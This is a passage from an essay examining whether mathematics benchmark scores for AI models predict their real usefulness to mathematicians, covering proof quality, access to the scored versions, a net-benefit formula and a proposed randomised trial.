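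A few months later, in July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think, a newer model than o3-mini, reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. FrontierMath was therefore a reasonable sign that later models would be better at proofs, even though it was a poor guide to what o3-mini could prove.

Other comparisons from 2025 also show that judging models by their final answers can give different results from judging them by their proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached correct final answers at similar rates but differed significantly in how often their proofs were valid. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini beat OpenAI's o1 on final answers, 71.5% to 62.5%. When the steps also had to be sound, Grok 3 mini's score fell to 6.0% and o1's to 8.0%. The change in ranking may be due to chance, but the drops in score are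 far too large to be.

Benchmarks seem to agree more closely when many of them are compared across many models. Epoch AI compared model rankings on about 15 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and other subjects, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, because a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

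A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Take nine models, three from each of three years, and two tests on which every newer model beats every older one. Within each year, the tests rank the three models in opposite orders. The rank correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Each year's best and worst models swap places, so their differences are 2 and the middle model's is 0. The squares add up to 24 over the three years, and the correlation is 1 − 144/720, or 0.8. The two tests agree very well overall, yet they give opposite advice to a mathematician who is choosing among this year's models.

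Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension accounted for about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores, with models that did well on one benchmark tending to do well on the others. A weaker second dimension separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were better at operating computers and doing office tasks, from models that were better at vision and advanced mathematics. This split still partly held in September 2026, when Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first on its mathematics index but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

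The dominant dimension may reflect one underlying ability that improves performance on every task, or it may arise because developers are working on many separate abilities at once to meet customer demand. If there is one underlying ability, a model that gets better at FrontierMath should also get better at finding lemmas and citing sources. Abilities that no popular benchmark measures could lag behind if developers are instead improving each ability separately. The Claude dimension is weak evidence for this second explanation.

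### Do mathematicians prefer the models with higher scores?

In the 2023 study by Collins and colleagues, participants who didn't know which model they were using most often ranked GPT-4 as the best assistant. They also preferred both chat models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, to InstructGPT. GPT-4 had also outscored ChatGPT on GHOSTS, which matches the participants' preference. This is the closest thing to a test of whether benchmark scores predict usefulness in mathematics, but it is very weak. Collins and colleagues did not compare their ratings with benchmark scores, and with only three models, a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the participants' order.

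The AI systems mathematicians choose are another clue to which ones are useful. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a model to search 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 for statements about AI. Of the 3,575 papers that disclosed using AI, 60% named an OpenAI system, 22% one from Anthropic and 9% one from Google.

These shares don't follow the scores closely. On the corrected version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 90.2% to 83.0%, a gap of about three problems, yet papers named OpenAI almost three times as often as Anthropic. Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and price, habit and university subscriptions also affect what people use. Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because some mathematicians choose a model for its scores, whether or not those scores predict usefulness.

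Jin and colleagues also found that authors credited AI with a substantive contribution, such as part of a proof, in 11.7% of combinatorics papers but only 1.9% of numerical analysis papers. Different disclosure customs may explain some of this gap. But if models really are more useful to combinatorialists, a single mathematics score will lead some mathematicians to expect too much from them and others too little.

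School contests show that a model's high score need not bring its users much benefit. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Beckett Bradford (2026), a high-school student, writes that AI has in effect solved the IMO. It has changed the way many students study, but Bradford has not seen it greatly improve their abilities or affect their results in supervised contests. The clearest effect was on a take-home test that could lead to a place on Canada's IMO team. The cutoff rose to a perfect score for the first time, and the organisers ended the test over concerns about cheating. This is one student's impression, and it may not carry over to research, because contest training is meant to improve the student, whereas a researcher may need only the proof.

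### Do more accurate models write better proofs?

The ratings that Collins and colleagues collected show that correct mathematics is usually more helpful than incorrect mathematics, but a correct proof can still be hard to read. The best data on this come from ProofRank, the benchmark in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, which compares 13 models' correct solutions to 382 competition problems. A model's accuracy had a rank correlation of between 0.2 and 0.4 with each of four qualities of its proofs: conciseness, simplicity, variety and freedom from heavy calculation. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.4 has a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be moderately strong or absent.

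Models with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in conciseness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 72.0% of the problems and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 71.2%, but based on their conciseness ratings, DeepSeek's proof would be expected to win about 98% of direct comparisons on conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was even wordier, with solutions that were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. If reading time is proportional to length, a proof that should take an hour to check would take three and a half hours.

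Users can ask for shorter proofs, but when the researchers strongly pressed the models to be brief, accuracy fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points because the models left out important steps or stated them without proof.

Only adaptivity, which is how often a model can solve a problem by a method the user asks for, correlated closely with accuracy (0.89). A strong correlation is almost guaranteed because a wrong solution also counts as a failure of adaptivity.

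ProofRank doesn't measure attribution, and its model judges may not prefer the same proofs as mathematicians. Still, evidence from research problems is consistent with its results. In First Proof's October 2026 batch, even ProofCouncil's citations were less reliable than its proofs. A year earlier, Epoch AI had judged Gemini 2.5 Deep Think precise and helpful for research but noted problems with its citations. Scientific American, summing up First Proof's June results, called models useful but deeply flawed assistants.

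### Which system earned the score?

A model's published score can be higher than that of the version mathematicians can use. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI tested the public version and got 11%. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, attributed OpenAI's results to much longer reasoning time than users could get.

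Harnesses cause a similar problem. In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that their system, the AI co-mathematician, had scored 48% on Tier 4, a record at the time, but only a few mathematicians had access to it. OpenAI also had not released the model behind its October 2026 papers.

Access to a model can also change after its developer publishes a score. Fable 5's scores stayed the same while it was suspended and nobody could use it. Even with access, users did not always get its answers. Hua notes that on Terminal-Bench, another programming benchmark, one in five Fable 5 runs switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal, so the published score combines results from both models.

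Scores are useful to a buyer only if they describe a product the buyer can get. Jiang and colleagues want researchers to evaluate "versioned workflows", meaning a particular model with particular tools and a fixed procedure. Most mathematicians would learn more from a result for a $200 subscription with web search and a two-hour limit than from a record score by an internal system.

### One score, different benefits

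Suppose that a mathematician asks a model to prove a lemma. The expected net benefit, in hours, is roughly

*pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*uL*.

Here *p* is the chance that the proof is correct, *V* is the number of hours a correct proof saves, and *c* is the number of hours needed to check the proof. If the proof is wrong, *u* is the chance that the mathematician misses the error, and *L* is the number of hours lost if that happens. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured, and use *V* = 20, *u* = 0.1 and *L* = 40.

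| Chance correct (*p*) | Checking time (*c*) | Expected saving (*pV*) | Expected loss from missed errors | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 hours | 14 hours | 1.2 hours | +6.8 hours |
| 0.7 | 15 hours | 14 hours | 1.2 hours | −2.2 hours |
| 0.3 | 6 hours | 6 hours | 2.8 hours | −2.8 hours |

The first two rows could describe the same model with the same score. An expert who checks the proof in six hours saves almost a working day, while a newcomer to the field who needs 15 hours would do better without the model. A badly written proof could also increase one person's checking time from six hours to 15.

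The model breaks even when *p* = (*c* + *uL*)/(*V* + *uL*), which with these numbers is about 0.42 for the expert and 0.79 for the newcomer. A ten-point rise in accuracy is worth as much as cutting 2.4 hours from the time it takes to check each proof. A developer could therefore help users as much by improving the writing as by improving the score.

A model is also more useful if it reports its failures, though this may not change its score. Suppose the model still proves 70% of lemmas but now reports failure in half of the other cases, so the newcomer has to check only 85% of the outputs. The net benefit becomes 14 − 0.85 × 15 − 0.15 × 4, or about +0.7 hours instead of −2.2.

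The formula also helps explain why literature search is so popular. Suppose a search succeeds only 30% of the time, saves two hours when it does, takes six minutes to check and carries almost no risk of a hidden error. Its expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 hours. The same success rate on a difficult proof would result in an expected loss.

The formula simplifies real work. A wrong proof may contain a good idea, as Marc Lackenby found, and some errors are obvious after ten minutes. The formula also leaves out what a mathematician learns from proving a lemma without help and the time referees spend on the result. At best, a benchmark estimates *p* for its own problems. The other four quantities depend on the task, the reader and how the model writes.

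A score on proofs is also weak evidence of how much a model will help with the rest of a project. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI raises their own productivity at mathematics by about 50%, although it can often do hours of work in minutes. The gain is not larger because AI speeds up only some parts of the job. If proofs took a third of the working time, a model that reduced that time to zero would raise output by a factor of 1/(1 − ⅓), or 1.5, and further improvement on proofs could not raise it above that.

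### The case for benchmarks and the case against

The best argument for benchmarks is that they showed the direction and rough timing of progress. dynomight remembers models as "interesting toys" in the summer of 2025, useful for a lot of things by late autumn, and astonishing by early 2026. Over the same months, the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 31%. dynomight recorded these memories in October 2026, so hindsight may have affected them, but the scores date from the time. Predictions of how long the problems would last were less accurate. Epoch AI, for example, suggested that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

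Defenders of benchmarks can add that the usual alternative is anecdote, which goes out of date faster. Testers can rerun a benchmark as soon as a new model appears, but a mathematician may need months to form a fair opinion of it. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland calls models useful research assistants and says that colleagues who have tried only earlier ones don't yet fully appreciate this. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, reasoned that models couldn't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics because, given their speed, they would then have produced far more results. Gowers wrote this on 12 August and expected the post to date quickly, and OpenAI released its 722 papers eight weeks later.

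Critics answer that scores and usefulness rising together is weak evidence that one predicts the other. Spending on computer chips also rose in 2025 and 2026, so it would have predicted the usefulness of models too. A mathematician can't use the trend to choose which of two current models to buy or to estimate how many hours it will save.

Critics' deeper objection is that benchmarks reward what people can grade. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis considers his own best theorem to be one he announced only as an informal remark on the last slide of a talk, so a benchmark built from published theorems would miss it. Frieder and colleagues similarly complain that existing datasets record the final proof but not the process that led to it. Once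 developers train for a score, the ungraded parts of research become even less likely to improve with it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

The best argument for checking correctness first is that a benchmark for clarity would otherwise reward vague, wrong proofs. When ProofRank counted wrong solutions too, Step-3.5-Flash overtook GPT-5.6 Sol on conciseness, although it had solved only 34.3% of the problems and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 93.4%. Many of Step-3.5-Flash's wrong solutions were short because they contained only a vague, high-level argument.

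Benchmark makers can also grade more aspects of an answer, as First Proof did by giving separate marks for exposition and attribution, but this makes tests harder to run. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that makers of new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four things: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading, and problems on which human experts still do better than models.

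The defenders have the stronger case on the overall trend, because the rise in scores made it reasonable to try models again in 2026, whatever one thought of them in 2024. The critics are right about choosing between the leading models, since differences in checking time, access and field easily outweigh small gaps in score.

### A trial with mathematicians' own problems

A randomised trial could measure usefulness directly. Sixty mathematicians from several fields might each list 12 tasks from their current research that they expect to take two to 20 hours, such as proving a lemma, finding a known result or checking a draft. They would predict how long each task would take without AI. The organisers would then randomly assign each of the 720 tasks to one of three models or to no AI. The models would have the same interface, tools and budget, with their names hidden and their versions fixed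 throughout.

The main outcome would be the total time to a finished result, including time spent writing prompts, reading and checking, with a limit of 20 hours. Six months later, participants would report any errors discovered since then and the time they had lost to them. These records would also provide real values for the net-benefit formula.

Each condition would have 180 tasks. If tasks typically took between 0.4 and 2.5 times as long as expected, even after adjusting for the person and the predicted time, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 23% reduction in working time from using a model instead of no AI, or from using one model instead of another.

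Referees who don't know which tasks involved AI would mark the results for correctness, exposition and attribution. If two referees each spent an hour and a half on every result in a random third of the set, the refereeing would take 720 hours. First Proof's 30 referees worked for two days in June 2026, or roughly 480 hours, so a funded project could manage this much refereeing.

Three models are too few to estimate a correlation between scores and usefulness. The organisers could learn more from the trial by choosing models that benchmarks rank differently, such as one that leads on final answers and another that leads on proofs. The trial would then show which benchmark gave the more useful model the higher score. Repeating it each year with new models would eventually provide enough pairs of scores and benefits to estimate the correlation.

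Hua warns that participants in randomised trials know researchers are watching them, often ignore the tool they receive, and usually work on the researchers' tasks instead of their own. A trial could let mathematicians bring their own problems, and usage logs would show who ignored the tool, but participants would still know they were being watched. Some mathematicians would also refuse to work without AI, and others would refuse to work with it, so the results would apply only to people willing to do both.

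Hours saved are still a narrow measure for anyone who agrees with Thurston. The organisers could ask participants to give a 20-minute talk on some of their results a month later, without notes. A specialist would question them and rate how well they understood the proofs.
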